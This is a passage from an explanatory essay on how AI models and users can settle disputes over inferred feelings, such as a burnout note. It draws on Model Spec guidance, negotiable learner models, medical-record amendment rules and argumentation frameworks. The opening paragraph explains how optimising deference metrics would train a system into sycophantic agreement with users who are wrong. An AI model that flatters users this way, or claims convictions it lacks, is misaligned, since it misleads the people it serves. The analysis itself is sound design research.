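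Another measure tracks how far the emotions the system infers over time differ from those the user reports. All of these measures treat the user's word as correct, so they can't detect denial. Suppose 100 users dispute a note that they are burnt out, and 60 are right while 40 are in denial. A system that always accepts the correction contradicts nobody and gets a perfect score of 0%, although it is wrong about 40 people. A system that judged all 100 correctly and said so would contradict those 40 and score 40%. If it kept to its view after they corrected it, it would also score worse on repeated errors. Training a system to improve these scores would therefore teach it to agree with users even when they are wrong.

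The measures are still useful. The rejected candidate had a legitimate complaint about a system that overrode what she said, and a count of overrides would have recorded it. Kim accepts that self-reports are fallible but still wants the person to have the last word. The measures suit that purpose as long as nobody reports them as measures of accuracy. Kim has also found something they miss. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* distinguishes overriding someone's account from "editorial smoothing". If the woman writes that she dreads every Monday and the chatbot replies that she seems to be having a demanding time, it has made her dread sound milder without contradicting her.

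In a June 2026 preprint that *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* discusses at length, Keito Inoshita tries to explain why better measurement wouldn't simply transfer authority to the machine. People who read the same message often label its emotion differently. More labellers would give a better estimate of how opinions divide, but the division may never disappear. Small groups also make the division look smaller than it is. If readers split evenly between "tired" and "burnt out", two randomly chosen readers will agree half the time, and a developer who has only their two answers would then see no ambiguity.

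A model's output of "sadness: 0.94" may therefore be only a prediction of the label most readers would choose. The 0.70 in the burnout calculation has to mean that about 70% of such notes are true of the people they describe. A developer who instead uses a classifier's confidence in its top label will get a wrong answer even with a perfect value of $q$.

Inoshita's argument is weaker as a reason to believe the user. Disagreement between outsiders shows that they are uncertain, but the user could be wrong too. He adds that the user has context outsiders lack, such as her history and bodily experience, and that a system should not have authority over something it can't recover even in principle. He allows a system limited authority where almost no ambiguity remains. Kim doesn't want a person's standing to depend on such a threshold, and would give her the last word even when the system is very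 reliable. Kim's position is easier to defend here, because a right that shrinks every time the software improves gives people little protection.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of that. This is close to the advice of Milli and colleagues to err on the side of obedience while still trying to understand what the person wants.

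The revised Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticises a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval. It also criticises one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgment with the model's. In its example, a user wants to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model may raise this and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

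OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance, in a subsection titled "consider context carefully", on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarises this as an instruction to adapt to what the model knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. On that reading, the assistant could suggest a lighter week because of an old note about burnout, but could not drop a project the user has asked for.

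The rule about instructions covers "keep the project in", but not "I'm not burnt out", which is a statement about her rather than a request. The Spec's honesty requirement is more relevant to that statement. As Newsroom America reports, the model should be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about, and it shouldn't adopt a view merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. An assistant that is still at 0.55 can therefore do what she asks, but it shouldn't claim to be convinced. Kim would go further, because under affective sovereignty the assistant should defer to her interpretation of her own feelings as well as to her instructions.

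OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully meet these aims yet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that users can find out how well a model meets them only by using it.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The angry email is fairly easy, because the user will probably have calmed down by the next morning and can then say whether she still wants to send it. A woman who denies being burnt out may keep denying it for a year. If she also tells the assistant never to mention the subject again, it can't both respect her decision and help her reconsider it.

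## What procedures can settle a disagreement between user and system?

The woman and her assistant may never agree about whether she is burnt out, but the assistant still needs rules for what to store and how to act while they disagree. Teaching software has had such rules since the 1990s. It estimates what each student knows, and students sometimes think the estimate is wrong. An *open learner model* shows them the estimate. In a *negotiated* learner model, the student and the program can also question each other's view and give reasons before anything changes.

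### Arguing with a teaching program

Bull and Pain (1995), in *Did I Say What I Think I Said*, wanted such arguments to make the estimate more accurate and to get students thinking about what they knew. Their program, Mr Collins, taught the placement of object pronouns in European Portuguese. It kept two ratings on a four-point scale from "very sure" to "very unsure". One was the student's confidence, and the other was the program's estimate from her answers. Thomson and Mitrovic (2010), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS*, describe what happened when the two were more than one step apart:

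1. The program opened a discussion of the difference.
2. The student could change her own rating. Before deciding, she could ask the program to justify its estimate, and it might show her last five attempts.
3. She could challenge the program's estimate instead, and might then have to answer a question to back up her challenge.
4. If they still disagreed, the program kept both ratings.

This protocol prevents either side from silently overwriting the other. In a study with nine people, students challenged estimates they disagreed with, and most were happy for the program to challenge them in return.

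In *STyLE-OLM*, Dimitrova (2003) aimed for a single model of the learner that both the learner and the system could accept. Her system discussed financial terms with learners of English. In one exchange, a student stated that the capital market deals in short-term investments, and the system asked why. He answered that it deals in treasury bills, which are short-term. He then checked both claims with the system, found support only for the second, and withdrew his original statement. The system removed the misunderstanding from its model of him.

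Seven students tried the system. The system's final models of them contained more statements about their beliefs than the initial models, and both the students and a teacher of financial terminology approved most of these statements. The teacher's approval makes this better evidence of accuracy than agreement between student and system alone. But some students found the dialogue confusing or frustrating.

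The student in the exchange also learned something, so the argument changed what the system was estimating, which is a success for a teaching system. But if an assistant persuades a woman to stop saying she was only tired, it may have changed only what she says.

Mabbott and Bull (2006), in *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, let students choose between editing the system's model of them directly, persuading the system to change it, and negotiating. In a negotiation, as described in *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018), the student registered her disagreement and proposed a change, and the system showed her its evidence, such as earlier answers that suggested a misconception. If she still disagreed, she could try to convince it by answering questions on the point. Students liked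 direct editing least, apparently because they didn't trust their own judgment, but Conati and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

### Did the children become more accurate?

The most detailed figures come from *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (Kerly and Bull, 2008). In the study, 25 children aged 10 and 11 used a program that asked science questions on six topics and showed them two ratings for each topic, their own and the program's. Some children could only look at the ratings and change their own. The others could also discuss the differences with a chatbot.

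At first, the child and the program disagreed on an average of 3.9 of the six topics. After two hours of use over two sessions, they disagreed on 1.5. The number fell by 3.2 topics for children with the chatbot and by 1.5 for the rest, even though the rest answered more questions (51 on average, compared with 35) and so had more chances to find out what they knew.

Kerly and Bull treat this as an improvement in self-assessment, but they measured only how closely the child's rating matched the program's. A child who gave in to the chatbot would count as more accurate. The chatbot also encouraged children to give in. It told them that "we still need to resolve this difference", and the first option on its menu was to change their own rating to match the program's. A final test that neither the child nor the program had seen would have shown whose ratings had improved.

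Still, children could change the program's estimate too. In one exchange, the program had rated a child's knowledge of evaporation as low because three of four answers were wrong. The child asked for more questions, got two right, and the rating rose to good. The program updated its estimate $y$ after each answer with the formula

$$y_t = (1-\alpha)\,y_{t-1} + \alpha\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets how much the latest answer counts. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 (an invented value), two right answers take a child from 0.20 to 0.44 and then to 0.61. The child's objection didn't raise the estimate by itself, but it led to questions that could.

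Researchers can also check accuracy by planting errors, because they then know which entries are false. Susan Bull and colleagues did this in 2008, and their results suggest that students who can directly edit the system's model of them may make it more accurate. In a later, similar experiment, most participants could fix planted misconceptions, but none correctly fixed planted statements about their knowledge.

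### Who decides if they still disagree?

Bull and Vatrapu (2012), in *Negotiated Learner Models for Today*, compare systems by who controls the outcome. Each rule would treat the burnout note differently:

| Rule | Teaching system | Result for "feels burnt out at work" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both views | Mr Collins | The note and her denial stay side by side |
| The student wins | xOLM | The note goes, even if it is true |
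| A test decides | EER-Tutor | The assistant would need a test for burnout |
| A teacher decides | EI-OSM | A third person, perhaps a clinician, hears both sides |

Giving the student the final say ensures that she can correct a wrong estimate, but it can also inflate the estimates. When Zapata-Rivera and Greer (2004) let 110 children discuss a model of their knowledge of biology, the children tended to raise their level rather than lower it. Letting a teacher decide avoids this but takes up the teacher's time. It also reveals the dispute to a third party, which an employee contesting a note about burnout may want to avoid.

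### Why a test can settle a dispute about knowledge

Thomson and Mitrovic built on EER-Tutor, a system that teaches database design. In their example, a student says he knows more about entities (the things a database describes) than the system estimates. The system asks which words in a problem are likely to stand for entities. He answers "big words", gets a hint, tries "nouns", and the system raises its estimate. In another example, a student gives two wrong answers and the system lowers its estimate, so a student who objects without good reason risks making her own record worse. Participants in an 11-person evaluation found the feature useful and enjoyable, but the study did not measure whether it made the estimates more accurate.

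The method works because students who don't know the answer usually can't produce it, however much they want a better rating. Suppose the system puts the probability that a student understands a concept at 0.30. Students who understand it answer correctly 90% of the time, and the rest guess correctly 20% of the time. One right answer raises the probability to 0.66, and a second, on a different question, raises it to 0.90. (Students can still pretend not to know something, but they rarely have a reason to.)

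The assistant could ask the woman whether she feels drained at the end of the day, but she can choose any answer. If an exhausted person who wants to hide it gives the same answers as a rested person, those answers don't help to tell them apart, and asking more questions won't either.

A few tests come closer to settling a disagreement. People who are short of sleep react more slowly, and they can't easily fake fast reactions. But a reaction test measures alertness, so a burnt-out woman might pass it if she had slept well, and a happy woman might fail because her newborn had kept her awake.

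### Keeping both accounts

When no test can decide, a record can hold both accounts. US health-privacy rules, known as HIPAA, set out a protocol for this:

1. The patient asks for a change to her record. The provider normally has 60 days to respond.
2. The provider may refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete, but must explain why in writing.
3. The patient may submit a statement of disagreement.
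4. The provider may write a rebuttal, and must give her a copy.
5. The provider attaches these documents to the disputed entry, and includes them or an accurate summary whenever it discloses that entry to someone else.

The protocol guards against a disputed judgment reaching the next doctor as though it were settled, but it doesn't fully cover inner states. Patients have no right to inspect psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separately, so the therapist can refuse to amend them.

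Many patients who read their medical notes report mistakes in them. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (2020), by Sigall Bell and colleagues, surveyed patients of three US health-care organisations. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one of their notes in the past year, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. Nobody checked whether the patients were right, and only about a fifth of the people invited answered the survey. Many of the mistakes concerned diagnoses, medical history or medication, which are usually easier to check than a mood.

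Very few patients ask for a formal change. David Hanauer and colleagues (2014) examined all 818 amendment requests that one US institution received over seven years. The requests came from 181 patients, roughly 0.2% of those who had asked for a copy of their records. The institution approved about half. The 0.2% and the 21% are only roughly comparable because the two studies covered different groups, but a procedure that requires a written request probably catches a small share of the errors that people notice.

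The GDPR's supplementary statement, under Article 16, works similarly but has no comparable list of steps. Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of data about her can have its use restricted while the holder checks it. The assistant would then keep the burnout note but stop using it in her weekly plans. But a check on a mood may never reach a result, so someone would have to decide when the restriction ends.

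The wording used to record her disagreement also matters. In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Anna Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same fictional patient, who was in severe pain from sickle cell disease. Those who read a note with stigmatising language, some of which cast doubt on his pain, had more negative attitudes towards him and chose less aggressive pain treatment. "Claims she was only tired" could have a similar effect on anyone who reads the assistant's notes. "Reports that she was tired for one week in March" is safer, and the assistant should mark burnout as "inferred from three messages" rather than record it as a fact.

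For someone who wants privacy, a dual record can make things worse, because the added statement draws attention to the disputed claim.

### Attacking a reason instead of the conclusion

An assistant that keeps both accounts still has to decide how strongly to hold its own. *Computational argumentation* offers a way to do this by representing a conclusion and the reasons for it as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a contestable system needs an explanation, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and the ability to change the system when an objection succeeds.

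They don't give a formula for the strength of a conclusion, but others in the field have. One widely used method, DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016, starts by giving every argument a base score between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant gives "she is burnt out" a base score of 0.50 and has two reasons for it:

- She sends work emails late at night (0.60).
- She wrote that she was dreading Monday (0.30).

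The method combines several supporting arguments with strengths $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ into a total support $s$, and does the same for attacking arguments to get a total attack $a$:

$$s = 1 - (1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots$$

An argument with base score $b$ then has the strength

$$\begin{cases} b + (1-b)(s-a) & \text{if } s \ge a \\ b - b\,(a-s) & \text{if } a > s \end{cases}$$

Here $s = 1 - 0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.72$, and nothing attacks the conclusion yet, so its strength is $0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.72 = 0.86$.

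The woman now explains that she works in the evenings because her closest colleague is in Vancouver. Her calendar confirms this, so the assistant gives her objection a score of 0.90. It attacks the reason about late emails, whose strength falls from 0.60 to 0.06. The total support drops to 0.34 and the strength of the conclusion to 0.67. Other responses would have had different effects:

| What she does | Strength of "she is burnt out" |
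|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 |
| Explains the late emails | 0.67 |
| Completely defeats both reasons | 0.50 |
| Only denies being burnt out, and the assistant scores her word at 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Only denies being burnt out, and the assistant scores her word at 0.90 | 0.41 |

The assistant can check her explanation of the emails, so it doesn't need to decide how well she knows her own feelings. But even if she defeats both reasons, the conclusion only returns to its starting score. To lower it further, she needs an argument that she is well, and her main evidence for that is her own word. The network doesn't determine how much her word should count, so the developer still has to choose a score.

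The method can also count the same evidence twice. If the assistant lists "sends emails late at night" and "is often online after 10 p.m." as separate reasons with scores of 0.60 each, the conclusion starts at 0.94. After she explains the emails, it falls only to 0.87, because the other reason still supports it. A developer should group reasons that have the same source, so that one good explanation counts against all of them. These strengths are not probabilities, so 0.86 doesn't mean that 86% of such notes are right.

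In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025), Gabriel Freedman and colleagues had language models write the supporting and attacking arguments and assign the scores. They also showed formally that changing the arguments or their scores affects the conclusion in the expected direction. They tested the method on general claims with known answers, so the results don't show how well it would handle claims about someone's mood.

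Successful objections can also change a general rule. In an example by Leofante and colleagues, a bank refuses loans to people with gaps in their employment. An applicant who took parental leave objects, and the bank adds an exception. If the assistant's developer likewise stopped treating late emails as a sign of burnout for people who work across time zones, one woman's explanation would help others who had never seen the assistant's notes about them. The developer can test such a change on other people's data first, but a bare "I'm not burnt out" contains no general rule to test.

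*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) turns the exchange into a dialogue with rules. A representative of the institution states the decision, and the person affected disputes it. The representative must then give a reason, which the person can answer with a stronger argument or by disputing one of its premises. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough argument left, and the appeal succeeds if that side is the representative. These rules prevent an institution from answering an objection by repeating its decision.

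In the scheme proposed by Dignum and colleagues, a bare assertion is the weakest kind of argument, and one based on the data the system received is the strongest. This ranking makes sense for an age on an identity card. For a feeling, it would favour the system, which can cite the user's emails, while the user's denial would probably count as a bare assertion. Institutions could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that a sincere report of a present feeling counts as evidence. Dignum and colleagues leave the list of permitted arguments to the institution and suggest that people should be able to contest the list too. The proposal hasn't been tested with users.

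### Showing the source and letting inferences expire

Few people will hold a formal debate with their assistant, so simpler on-screen features may matter more. In *Who Am I?*, Barbosa, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested several such features together. For two weeks, 25 people used a browser extension and a phone app that built a simulated advertising profile from what they did. Someone who walked into a Starbucks, for example, got a notification that they might see advertisements for coffee and tea. Participants could see which action led to any item in the profile, remove the item, or mark it as sensitive so that the app would notify them whenever it came up again.

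Some of the app's inferences were about temporary states. For example, it added "had little sleep" if a phone had charged for less than seven hours overnight. If the app shows the charging time, a user who plugged her phone in late can see why the inference is wrong. Otherwise, she would have to argue about how she slept. The app deleted these temporary items at the end of each day, so unnoticed errors did little lasting harm.

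Seeing their profile develop helped participants anticipate which actions would lead to which advertisements. Some removed items to avoid irrelevant advertisements, and others to hide private activities. Barbosa and colleagues didn't test whether the profiles became more accurate. Participants spent an average of 84 minutes looking at their profiles, but this was a paid study, and few people would do the same at home. Participants also expected the software to detect when an inference was wrong, out of date or off-limits, which such systems typically don't do. Developers who rely on users to find errors may therefore have users who assume the software is already checking for them.

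Deleting everything at midnight suits a bad night's sleep but not burnout, which can last for months. An inference could instead fade gradually towards the general rate. If $p_0$ is the original probability that she is burnt out, $b$ the share of similar people who are, and $h$ the time in which half of the difference disappears, then after time $t$

$$p_t = b + (p_0 - b)\,2^{-t/h}$$

With $p_0 = 0.70$, $b = 0.20$ and $h = 30$ days, a note from early March fades to about 0.26 by early June unless new evidence supports it, without the woman having to do anything. But the right value of $h$ is unknown, and if it is too short, the assistant will forget a problem she still has.

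### Asking first

An assistant can also ask before it stores an inference, but too many questions would annoy the user and teach her to click "yes" without reading. The assistant could ask about only the most personal inferences. For the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues collected, asking only about entries that mentioned emotions would have meant two or three questions per person.

The system can also ask before acting on an inference. *Agentic University* (2026) describes a teaching system that lets learners correct its assumptions during an opening conversation. When later results suggest that a learner needs a different plan, the system proposes one and applies it only after the learner confirms. Under the same rule, the system could not change the woman's weekly plan without her confirmation, even if it kept the inference about burnout.

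Separate buttons for "this is wrong", "this is no longer true" and "don't use this" would help the assistant make the right change to the record. No one has tested whether they would also produce more truthful corrections.

### A veto over inferences about mental health

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, criticise mental health technology for treating users as passive. They argue that much of it assumes enough sensor data will reveal a person's state, collects people's data without asking them to interpret it, and measures success by how well a model predicts labels. They base this on 24 studies chosen to illustrate the argument rather than represent the field, and acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

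One proposal is that no single source should count as ground truth. When sources disagree, the system should show the user the disagreement instead of averaging it away. In one scenario, a student's watch detects bodily arousal while she reports feeling calm. The system asks whether something explains the difference, and she realises that she had caffeine before an exam. The system records this and becomes less likely to treat similar patterns as a problem.

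Asking her is better than labelling her as stressed, but people readily produce plausible explanations for things they don't understand, as the shoppers did with the stockings. If caffeine was only part of the cause, a single answer could make the system overlook real stress before later exams. It would be safer to apply her explanation only to that day and ask again if the pattern returns without coffee.

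Another of their scenarios closely resembles the burnout example. An employer's well-being software infers a risk of burnout from an employee's work messages and sleep. Before suggesting changes at work or sharing anything with a manager, it asks her to confirm, modify or reject the inference. She explains that she is temporarily caring for someone, so the software does not pursue the matter with her employer and offers her private help.

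Chen and Zhao call this power to reject an inference a veto, and they limit it in three ways:

- It covers what the system concludes and does, but not what it collects. The sensor data may stay, so the software could later draw the same conclusion again.
- The amount of confirmation depends on the stakes. Minor feedback may need none, while an irreversible action needs explicit consent.
- It doesn't fully apply in emergencies. If a signal is ambiguous, the system first asks the user. If she doesn't reply or the estimated risk rises, it offers crisis resources and explains who, if anyone, can see her data. Above a critical level, it follows a plan that she agreed to beforehand.

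In the scenario, the employee is right. If she were burnt out and rejected the inference anyway, the software would record a false explanation, but her manager still wouldn't see it and she would still get the offer of private help. The veto therefore limits the damage from a wrong inference without anyone having to find out whether it was wrong. Chen and Zhao present it as a design idea for others to test, and say their paper provides no evidence that it works.

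### Keeping the dispute from the employer

A veto protects her less if the employer can see that she used it. Suppose 100 employees can each choose whether to share a burnout result with their manager, and 20 have high-risk results. If the other 80 all share theirs, the manager knows what the remaining 20 results are without seeing them. Even if 10 of the 80 also keep theirs private, two-thirds of those who don't share have high-risk results.

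The software could avoid this by never giving managers individual results, shared or not. Managers could still see an average for a large department, which may be enough to show that the workload is too high. The record of corrections needs the same protection, because an employer would be almost as interested in who disputed a burnout note as in the notes themselves.

The soldiers reported more symptoms when their names weren't attached. That is some reason to expect that this separation would make employees' corrections more honest, but only if they believed the promise.
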